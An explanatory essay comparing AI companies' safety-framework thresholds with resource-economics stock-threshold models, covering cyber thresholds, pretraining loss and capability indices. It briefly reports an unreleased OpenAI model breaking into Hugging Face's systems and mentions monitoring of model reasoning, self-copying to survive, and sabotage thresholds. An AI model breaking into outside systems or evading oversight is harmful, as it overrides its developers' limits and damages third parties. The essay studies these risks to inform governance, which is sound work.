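# Do Dangerous AI Capabilities Fit Stock-Threshold Models?

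## What an AI danger threshold is, and the economic model it resembles

An AI danger threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. AI companies and lawmakers use such thresholds to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. Their reasoning resembles a family of models in resource economics, in which a quantity builds up until it passes an unknown level and a disaster follows.

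The decision-makers in those models are like people walking in the dark towards a cliff. They know there is an edge ahead, but not how far away it is. Each step forward brings them something they want, but may also take them over the edge. The ground behind them is safe, because it has already held their weight. They have to decide whether to go on, when to move and where to stop, without being able to see the edge.

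Economists would treat the distance walked as a *stock*, a quantity that present actions add to and that carries over into the future. Carbon in the air is one example. Each year's emissions add to what is already there, and at some concentration, which nobody knows in advance, an ice sheet may begin to collapse irreversibly. For AI, the stock would be capability, meaning what the most advanced systems can do. Each more capable system would add to it without anyone knowing how close the danger threshold is.

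### Hidden and declared thresholds

The cliff edge stands for the *hidden threshold*, the real but unknown level of the stock beyond which a catastrophe follows. Suppose the walkers agree, before they set out, to put on harnesses after a thousand paces. The thousandth pace is a *declared threshold*, a level that somebody has chosen and written into a policy or a law, at which safeguards fall due. The walkers hope it comes before the edge, but they chose it without having seen the edge, so it may come long before or some way after. Once they have counted a thousand paces, they know how far they have walked, but all they know about the edge is that they have not reached it yet.

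The two are easy to confuse, since people call both of them thresholds. When a company announces that one of its systems has reached a critical threshold, it has compared the system's test results with a criterion in its own policy. Whether the result means a catastrophe is near depends on how well the policy's writers guessed where the danger begins. Anthropic, which makes the Claude systems, acknowledges this in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It says that in October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or be too cautious "relative to the actual threshold of concern".

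### How a safety framework works

An *AI model* is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. It consists largely of a vast set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust repeatedly until the program handles text and tasks well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this adjustment takes. People often use it as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

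A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence one in which AI models try to carry out a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network. The *release condition* is how a developer makes a model available: to its own staff only, to vetted outsiders, to the public through an online service, or as weights that anyone may download. It matters because people who hold the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, while the operator of a service can cut a user off.

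A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking declared thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to set out the levels at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In their account, a good framework centers on a conditional promise: if a measure of risk reaches a stated level, the protections must reach a stated level too, and a developer that cannot provide them should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

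Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, applies, is the clearest example of how these thresholds work. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm if it had no safeguards. It tests models against this level and also sets a lower "alert threshold", which should trigger before a model can reach the critical level between full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

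When a model reaches the alert threshold, internal and external experts judge how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response. Usually that means guarding the weights against theft and adding protections against misuse, such as monitoring. Google can release a model at the critical level to outsiders only after a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. The critical level corresponds to the edge of the cliff, and the alert threshold is a mark that Google sets short of its estimate of the edge and can move as the estimate improves.

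Frameworks began as voluntary promises but now carry legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as leaving companies to design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Under these laws, companies still largely decide where their own thresholds lie.

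### Cyber thresholds at three companies

Left to choose, companies have drawn different lines for the same danger. Cyberattacks are a clear case.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and the automation of research. A 2025 version mentioned the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as a possible danger, but left both the threshold and the safeguards open. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling the matter. Anthropic continues to test for cyber ability and says it may pause development in cases the policy does not cover, so it can still take precautions, but there is no stated level of cyber ability at which outsiders could demand them.

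Google defines its one cyber threshold by harm. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This wording did not change in version 3.1 (April 2026).

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and defines both by what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach. The company was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but was still applying the Critical threshold in September.

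| Policy | Cyber threshold | Basis of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | None |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Harm |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
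| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical | Without human help, finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or plans and executes a novel attack from a general goal | Capability |

Anterola and colleagues judge that Google's threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same harm, and that neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Although Google's threshold and High are similar, a model can meet the wording of High without meeting Google's. For example, a model might automate whole attacks on moderately defended networks, but the owners might repair the damage so quickly that the added harm stays small.

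Each wording has a drawback. Google's describes the hidden threshold directly, because harm is what people are worried about, but no test of a model can show by itself that the model has reached it. Someone must first decide what "severe" means and estimate how often attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would do. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks then in force and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. They also found that thresholds often rested on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

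OpenAI's wording comes closer to being testable, but it may leave out some ways AI could become dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that AI might make human attackers vastly more effective before it automates their work, and so without meeting the High threshold. The objection seems sound for the word "automating", but OpenAI could still count such a model under the broader phrase about removing bottlenecks.

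### A declared threshold in use

OpenAI first had to act on its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert opinions, it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and set automated monitors to watch the model's reasoning for risky actions, including during training.

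The doubt was resolved by September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the first model the company has placed at Critical. OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later the company released the model to the public with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

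Astra reached the threshold OpenAI had set, and OpenAI added safeguards and continued, as its framework allows. Whether Astra also passed a hidden threshold is a separate question. If no catastrophe follows, OpenAI may have set its threshold well below the hidden one, the safeguards may have worked, or the harm may be slow to appear.

An incident from the same summer suggests that trouble can begin below a declared threshold. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, and since it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the model that broke in had not received that rating. A break-in is far from a catastrophe and does not show where the threshold for one lies. According to Axios, OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the danger depended on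 the conditions in which the model ran as well as on its ability.

### Moving the line

Companies also revise their declared thresholds. Anthropic at first treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stricter standard. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In July it changed its threshold for automated AI research, so that it would no longer count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up the work but overall progress held steady or slowed. Anthropic admits that this last threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Better understanding may justify all of these revisions, but none of them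 changed the point at which AI capabilities actually become dangerous.

A rule in Anthropic's first policy, since abandoned, comes closest to the economists' way of thinking. It required the company to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the next danger level, measured by how far it had scaled up training. The buffer was therefore a distance to the danger level on a single scale. Looking back after a year, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It replaced the fixed figure with a request for informal estimates of what further scaling would do. It kept a timetable based partly on the same scale, with a full assessment due after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with the gains from better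 methods.

A fixed buffer of that kind makes sense if capability is one measurable quantity and the threshold doesn't move. The simplest form of the economic model also assumes that one decision-maker controls the pace, that everyone sees a crossing when it happens, and that nothing reveals where the threshold is beforehand. Does capability behave like a stock with a fixed hidden threshold?

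## How the stock-threshold model works

In an early version of the stock-threshold model, the economist Murray Kemp asked in 1976 how fast a person should eat a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for a mineral deposit whose owner learns how much it held only when it runs out. If the owner knew the size, the best plan would be to consume a little less as time went on. Kemp showed that the best rate does not have to fall when the size is unknown, as Kumar (2005) recounts in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*.

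In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) studied disasters that cut a society's consumption to zero, either temporarily, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanently, as with running out of an irreplaceable resource.

In *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) applied this kind of reasoning to wildlife. They began with the Tellico dam in Tennessee, a $100 million project that was almost complete in 1973 when a zoologist discovered a fish called the snail darter in the river. They then imagined a species that needs a minimum amount of water, which biologists do not know exactly, and asked how much water people should divert. In 1996 they extended the approach to global warming. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) put a hidden threshold into a numerical model of the climate and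 the world economy.

The stock falls towards the threshold in the river and rises towards it in the atmosphere. The logic is the same in both directions, so the version below uses only a rising stock.

### Beliefs about the threshold

The model has a stock, *Q*, and a hidden threshold, *S*. A single decision-maker, whom economists call the planner, controls *Q* but does not know *S*. The function *F* describes her starting beliefs about *S*. *F(Q)* is the probability, judged before anyone takes a step, that the threshold is at or below *Q*. If *F*(0.3) is 0.3, she sees a 30% chance that the threshold is at 0.3 or lower. The slope of *F*, written *f*, is her probability density at each level.

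Suppose the stock reaches 0.3 and nothing happens. In the basic model the catastrophe strikes as soon as the stock passes the threshold, so the planner can rule out every value of *S* below 0.3. She then divides the probabilities of the remaining values by 1 − *F(Q)*, the probability she originally gave to getting this far safely, so that they add up to 100% again. Statisticians call this *truncation*. The remaining values keep their relative probabilities, so if 0.4 and 0.9 looked equally likely before, they still do.

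The result is the *threshold hazard*:

*h(Q) = f(Q) / (1 − F(Q))*

This is the chance, per unit of further stock, that the threshold lies just ahead, given that the stock has not passed it yet.

Reaching a level without crossing the threshold is evidence that the level is safe, but it can make the next step look more dangerous, because the threshold must now lie in a smaller range. In an earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) assumed that a climate threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming. By their figures, the highest temperature reached by 2005 was about 0.73°C above the 1900 level. Under these assumptions, another tenth of a degree had about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold. If the world warmed to 3°C without crossing it, the next tenth would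 have about an 8% chance.

The hazard can also stay constant, as it does when beliefs follow an exponential distribution. The next step then looks exactly as risky after a long safe run as it did at the start. Someone with those beliefs should eat a cake at a steady rate, a result that Kumar credits to Loury and Gilbert. Kumar considers a rising hazard more realistic for a deposit of limited size, since the deposit has to run out at some point. Most of the results below also depend on the hazard rising, or at least not falling.

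### The stopping rule

The planner also needs to know what she gains by adding to the stock and what she could lose. The *marginal gain*, *g*, is the value of one more unit of stock if no catastrophe occurs. It includes the immediate benefit, minus any ordinary harm the higher stock does later, such as gradual warming. The *damage*, *D*, is the value of staying at the current level forever minus the value of whatever remains after a catastrophe. Both discount future benefits and losses.

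Suppose the planner stands at a safe level and considers a very small step, of size *d*. The step brings her a gain of *g × d*. The chance that the threshold lies within the step is *h × d*, so the expected loss is *h × d × D*. The size of the step appears on both sides and cancels out. She should go on as long as *g* is greater than *hD*, and stop where

*g = h(Q) × D*

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) derive this condition for the case where a catastrophe immediately follows a crossing. They assume that as the stock grows, the marginal gain falls but the hazard and the damage never do. The two sides of the equation can then be equal at only one stock level. If the hazard rose and fell instead, they might be equal at several levels, and the planner would have to compare those levels.

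If a planner knew the threshold, and a catastrophe would do more harm than crossing could do good, she would let the stock rise to the threshold and stop there, without risk. When she doesn't know the threshold, she has to accept some chance of a catastrophe whenever she lets the stock exceed its previous peak.

### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then *F(Q)* = *Q*, *f* = 1, and the hazard is 1/(1 − *Q*). Suppose also that each unit of stock brings a gain of 2, and that a catastrophe causes a loss of 1 whenever it happens but doesn't take away the gains already made. The planner stops when 2 = 1/(1 − *Q*), at *Q* = 0.5.

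Now suppose she starts from a level of 0.2 that she knows to be safe. The threshold lies somewhere in the remaining range of 0.8, and she covers 0.3 before stopping, so her chance of a catastrophe on the way is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The table compares this plan with some alternatives, assuming that a catastrophe ends the advance.

| Planned stopping point | Chance of a catastrophe on the way | Expected gain minus expected damage |
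|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (stay put) | 0% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 100% | −0.20 |

The best plan has more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, for a net benefit of only 0.11. The rule weighs expected gains against expected losses and sets no limit on the total risk. Someone who refused to accept more than a 10% chance of catastrophe would have to stop at 0.28. AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to setting a limit of this kind.

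The answer is also sensitive to the inputs. With these beliefs, the stopping point is 1 − *D/g*, where *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. If *D* were 1.5, the stopping point would fall to 0.25, and if *D* were 2 or more, a planner at zero would not start.

Beliefs about whether a threshold exists matter just as much, so two people who agree on the benefits of going on and the cost of a disaster could still disagree about whether to stop. Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds?*, allows for the possibility that the planner could use a resource to its limit without meeting a threshold. Suppose the planner in the example gives that possibility a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly between 0 and 1. The hazard then never rises above 1, so the expected loss from another unit never exceeds 1, while the gain stays at 2. Starting from 0.2, she would go all the way to 1 and accept a 44%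 chance of catastrophe.

### Why there are many resting points

Suppose instead that the planner inherits a stock of 0.6, which has proved safe. The hazard there is 2.5, so another unit would add 2.5 in expected damage but only 2 in benefits. She therefore stays at 0.6. Going back to 0.5 would give up benefits without making a catastrophe any less likely, because both levels are safe.

The same reasoning applies at every safe level between 0.5 and 1. A planner who starts below 0.5 climbs to 0.5, and one who starts above it stays where she is. The resting points therefore form an interval.

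Liski and Salanié give the general version, which they credit to Tsur and Zemel. The interval begins where *g* equals *hD* and ends where *g* falls to zero. Above that, the planner lowers the stock because of its ordinary harm, whether or not there is a risk of catastrophe. In the example, the gain never falls, so the interval extends to 1.

The planner's final stock therefore depends on her initial stock, which economists call *hysteresis*. Two planners with the same values and starting beliefs might stop at 0.5 and 0.6 only because one inherited a higher stock. The planner at 0.5 would refuse to move to 0.6 because the move carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the planner at 0.6 has no reason to move back because that risk has already passed.

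If AI capability followed this model, a company that had reached a new level without a catastrophe would have no safety reason to return to a lower one, however reckless the advance had been. It would have a reason not to advance further, but in the basic model it could find out whether a higher level was safe only by reaching it.

### The model applied to the climate

The example treats the damage as a fixed sum, but Lemoine and Traeger made it depend on what happens after the threshold is crossed. In one version of their climate model, crossing it makes temperatures respond more strongly to carbon dioxide, and in another it weakens the ability of land and oceans to absorb the gas. Governments then adjust their policies to the new conditions, so the damage is the difference between the best future they could have had without the crossing and the best one still open to them.

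This gives the planner another reason for caution, because each ton of carbon dioxide raises the chance of crossing the threshold and may also do more harm after it is crossed. In Lemoine and Traeger's calculations, a severe weakening of the land and oceans as carbon sinks raises the best carbon tax in 2015 from about $10 to $14 per ton of carbon dioxide. The prospect of a severe increase in the climate's sensitivity lowers peak warming on the best path from 3.3°C to 2.8°C. They also find in their 2014 article that the effect on the best tax grows over time.

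These results support more caution, but not an immediate stop to warming. They also depend on the planner's starting beliefs about where the threshold might be, which are partly a choice even for a physical quantity that scientists have measured for more than a century. Lemoine and Traeger chose an upper limit of 4.27°C so that the expected threshold would be 2.5°C, which they considered consistent with political targets and with a survey of the risks. They also tested limits from 3°C to 9°C.

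### One step or many

Diekert shows that, contrary to intuition, approaching an unknown danger in small steps brings no benefit in the basic model. He mainly studies a group of users who share a resource, but he first solves the problem for a single planner. The resource renews itself completely in every period as long as total use stays at or below a hidden threshold. If use ever exceeds it, the resource collapses for good. The planner knows that the current level of use is safe and can either keep to it or try a higher one.

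Diekert finds that the resource user should raise her use only in the first period, if at all. If the resource survives, she should stay at the new level from then on.

This is because a step reveals only whether the new level is safe. A planner who safely reaches 0.5 learns that the threshold is not below 0.5, but not whether it is at 0.51 or 0.99. In the earlier example, going from 0.2 to 0.5 in one step leaves a 62.5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With a pause at 0.35, the chances are about 81% for the first half and 77% for the second, which multiply to the same 62.5%. The pause delays the benefits of reaching 0.5 without reducing the risk.

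The best step also shrinks as the safe level rises, because the planner has more to lose and less to gain. Diekert works out a case in which the benefit grows with the square root of use and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 1. If a benefit next period is worth 80% of the same benefit now, his formula gives a step of about 0.42 from a starting level of zero, 0.2 from a level of 0.2, and no step from levels of about 0.38 or higher.

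The one-step result depends on the assumption in Diekert's model that overshooting the threshold by a little is as bad as overshooting it by a lot. He contrasts this with Rob's 1991 work on firms that add capacity to serve a market of unknown size. For those firms, building far too much costs much more than building slightly too much, so it makes sense to expand gradually.

A planner may also have ordinary reasons to go slowly. In Tsur and Zemel's models, each additional unit of water that people divert at one time is worth less to them than the one before, so it can be worthwhile to spread the use out even though the planner learns nothing more about the threshold by doing so.

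In the simplest form of the model, slowing AI development therefore does not make a given advance safer. A slower pace could help if people learned about the danger along the way, if they used the time to build better protections, or if a smaller overshoot did less harm, but the basic model leaves out these possibilities.

### When stopping does not remove the danger

In another family of models, the danger continues after the planner stops. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, describe a coral reef weakened by overfishing. A disturbance such as bleaching may then leave it covered in algae. Heavier fishing makes this more likely, but a reef that has survived a certain level of fishing so far may not survive the same level next year.

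Economists call these *hazard-rate models*, and Clarke and Reed published an influential one in 1994. "Hazard" has a different meaning here. It is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, so the planner faces a risk even when the stock is constant. If that chance is 2% a year at some level, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years at that level is about 36%. As long as the yearly chance does not fall towards zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Diekert considers this a problem and prefers the threshold model, in which people can avoid the disaster by staying at a level that has proved safe.

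Tsur and Zemel write in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* that the right model depends on the source of the uncertainty. A threshold model fits when the danger lies at a definite stock level but people do not know where, while a hazard-rate model fits when the trigger is random, such as bad weather or an outbreak of disease. The best policy also differs, because with a random trigger no level is completely safe and lowering the stock can reduce the risk. Instead of the threshold model's interval of resting points, there are separate points, often only one, and the planner moves the stock towards such a point from above or below.

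Polasky and colleagues find that the risk of a random harmful event does not always justify caution. If a collapse would wipe out the whole stock and the planner cannot change its likelihood, she should use the resource faster while it lasts. If the event would only slow the resource's growth, and a larger stock makes the event less likely, she should use less.

Economists sometimes disagree about which family a model belongs to. Tsur and Zemel list Cropper's 1976 article among the models with random triggers, while Polasky and colleagues describe it as having a threshold in an unknown place. Hoel, in *Resource extraction, uncertainty, and learning*, groups it with Kemp's work on deposits of unknown size. The disagreement may arise because Cropper analyzed both pollution and the exhaustion of a resource.

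AI may present both kinds of danger. A new ability could make a catastrophe possible, as in a threshold model. But once criminals have access to a capable system, each further year of use gives them another chance to do harm, even if the system never improves.

### The five assumptions

The stopping rule, the interval of resting points and the one-step result all belong to a simplified world. Five assumptions define it:

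1. There is a single, measurable stock. The planner knows its current level and can tell whether it is higher than before. Most versions also let her predict exactly how her actions will change it. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) relaxes this last condition by adding random changes in the stock that she cannot control.

2. The threshold is fixed. If it could move, a level that was safe last year might be dangerous today, and the planner could no longer rule out the levels she had already passed.

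3. One controller decides how far to go. She receives the whole gain and bears the whole damage, so she has no reason to take a risk at someone else's expense or to hurry because a rival might go first.

4. Everyone sees a crossing when it happens. The absence of a catastrophe then proves that the current level is safe. Liski and Salanié object that this fits most real situations badly, because a disaster may already be on its way before anyone notices.

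5. Nothing gives advance warning. The planner cannot look ahead, test the ground or notice that the edge is getting closer, so she can learn whether a higher level is safe only by going there.

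## Whether AI capability can be measured as a single stock

To use the stopping rule, a planner needs a number for *Q*. She can measure carbon dioxide by sampling the air, but there is no agreed way to measure AI capability. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about what to measure.

AI capability behaves only partly like a stock, which builds up, lasts and responds to people's decisions. A single number for capability is useful only if capability behaves roughly like a stock.

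### What stays and what can be taken back

The closest thing to *Q* for AI is the highest level of capability that any model has reached. Knowledge of how to train models builds up, because each development team starts from what earlier teams learned, but a new model's abilities do not add to the previous model's as each ton of carbon dioxide adds to the last. A new release may therefore leave the highest level unchanged. For example, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, did not advance beyond the company's most capable earlier model. In the basic stock-threshold model, such a release carries no new risk of crossing the threshold.

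Knowledge is harder to remove than carbon, because nobody can withdraw a method or a model's weights once a developer has published them. Shutting down an online service reduces what the public can do with AI, but the developer still has the weights and knows how to train a similar model. The capability in use can therefore fall while the capability that people know how to build stays the same or rises.

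The capability of finished models can also fall behind what known training methods could produce if companies agree to limit the models they train. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would still have a reason to look for better training methods. Unused improvements would accumulate while the limit held. If someone stole them, or a company broke the agreement, capability could rise quickly, perhaps to near where it would have been without a limit. Measurements of finished models alone would show a level stock under the limit and then an unusually large jump.

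A developer's control over capability is also indirect. The developer chooses the computing power, data and training methods, but has to test the model to find out what it can do.

### A step the size of a model

The stopping rule compares the gain and the risk of a very small step, but AI capability advances one model at a time, and some of those steps are large.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a recent example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a bigger jump in capability than most earlier releases brought, including the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, to help them defend software, although its safety framework did not require this restriction.

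To estimate the size of the jump, Anthropic used a *capability index*, a single score that combines the results of many tests. It compared how fast its best models' scores rose before and after a break in the trend. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. Only a few models came after each break, so one release could account for most of the difference. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered only cyber ability and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

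Large steps leave a planner with fewer choices. In the earlier worked example, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best stopping point was 0.5. Suppose a developer has safely reached 0.45. Continuing to 0.5 would carry a 9% chance of catastrophe. But if the developer's next model would land at 0.7, it must either stay at 0.45 or take the whole step, with a 45% chance of catastrophe.

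The steps in capability look smaller inside a company, because developers save versions of a model during training and these versions differ in ability. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before it let staff use an early version widely. A developer could stop at several such points before finishing a model. In the basic stock-threshold model, stopping would not make development any safer, but it could help if tests at those points gave some warning.

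### Pretraining loss as the measure

Training compute is one candidate for *Q*, but it measures an input, and better methods keep changing how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in a set of texts, then average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 50% for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity* expresses the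 same quantity on a different scale.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from this prediction training, and that most other techniques only harness it. If so, loss should track the source of many different abilities. Loss also has a practical advantage over tests with a maximum score, which stop being informative once models approach that score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up while many such tests have become obsolete. Raschka is struck by how well loss still matches the performance people notice in practice.

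Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. These limits would be declared thresholds, and he does not claim to know where the hidden ones lie. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he does not know what they will be, and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

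OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on computer code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by researchers at the evaluation organization METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The flat part of that curve is a problem for anyone who wants to use loss as *Q*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that time, but nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training. Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord raised. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test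 code is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He values loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

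Loss does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan used to illustrate this with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index range from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below o1 and o3.

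The table shows these figures next to estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind Anthropic's index. The paper's estimates use a different scale, and those for o1 and o3 apply to the models at their highest effort setting.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
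| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

On both scales, GPT-4.5 lies a little less than halfway between GPT-4o and o3. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues used Epoch AI's public data and Anthropic combined the same data with its own test results. But the ranking does not depend on Anthropic's private tests alone.

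Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A planner worried about crossing a dangerous threshold needs an upper bound to know how capable the model could already be.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would behave under a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, describes both. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

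To show how loss could be manipulated, Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. If a company replaced next-token prediction with a different training goal, it could also be unclear whether this was cheating or ordinary research. Davidmanheim nevertheless considers loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

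Comparing companies' models by average loss per token is difficult even when everyone acts in good faith, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a word's total loss is 1.8, a model that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into three averages 0.6. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit for this reason alone. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than the number of tokens would remove the effect of how each model splits the text.

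Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss as one measure among several, since it would slow some progress and developers could improve the limit over time. However, they think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, *Q* could pass a dangerous level without any change in the loss.

### How a capability index is built

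A capability index measures finished models, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. It starts from *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark is useful for comparing models for long, because recent models all score close to 100% on an easy one and older models all score close to zero on a hard one. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common.

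Ho and colleagues get around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They assume that

*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

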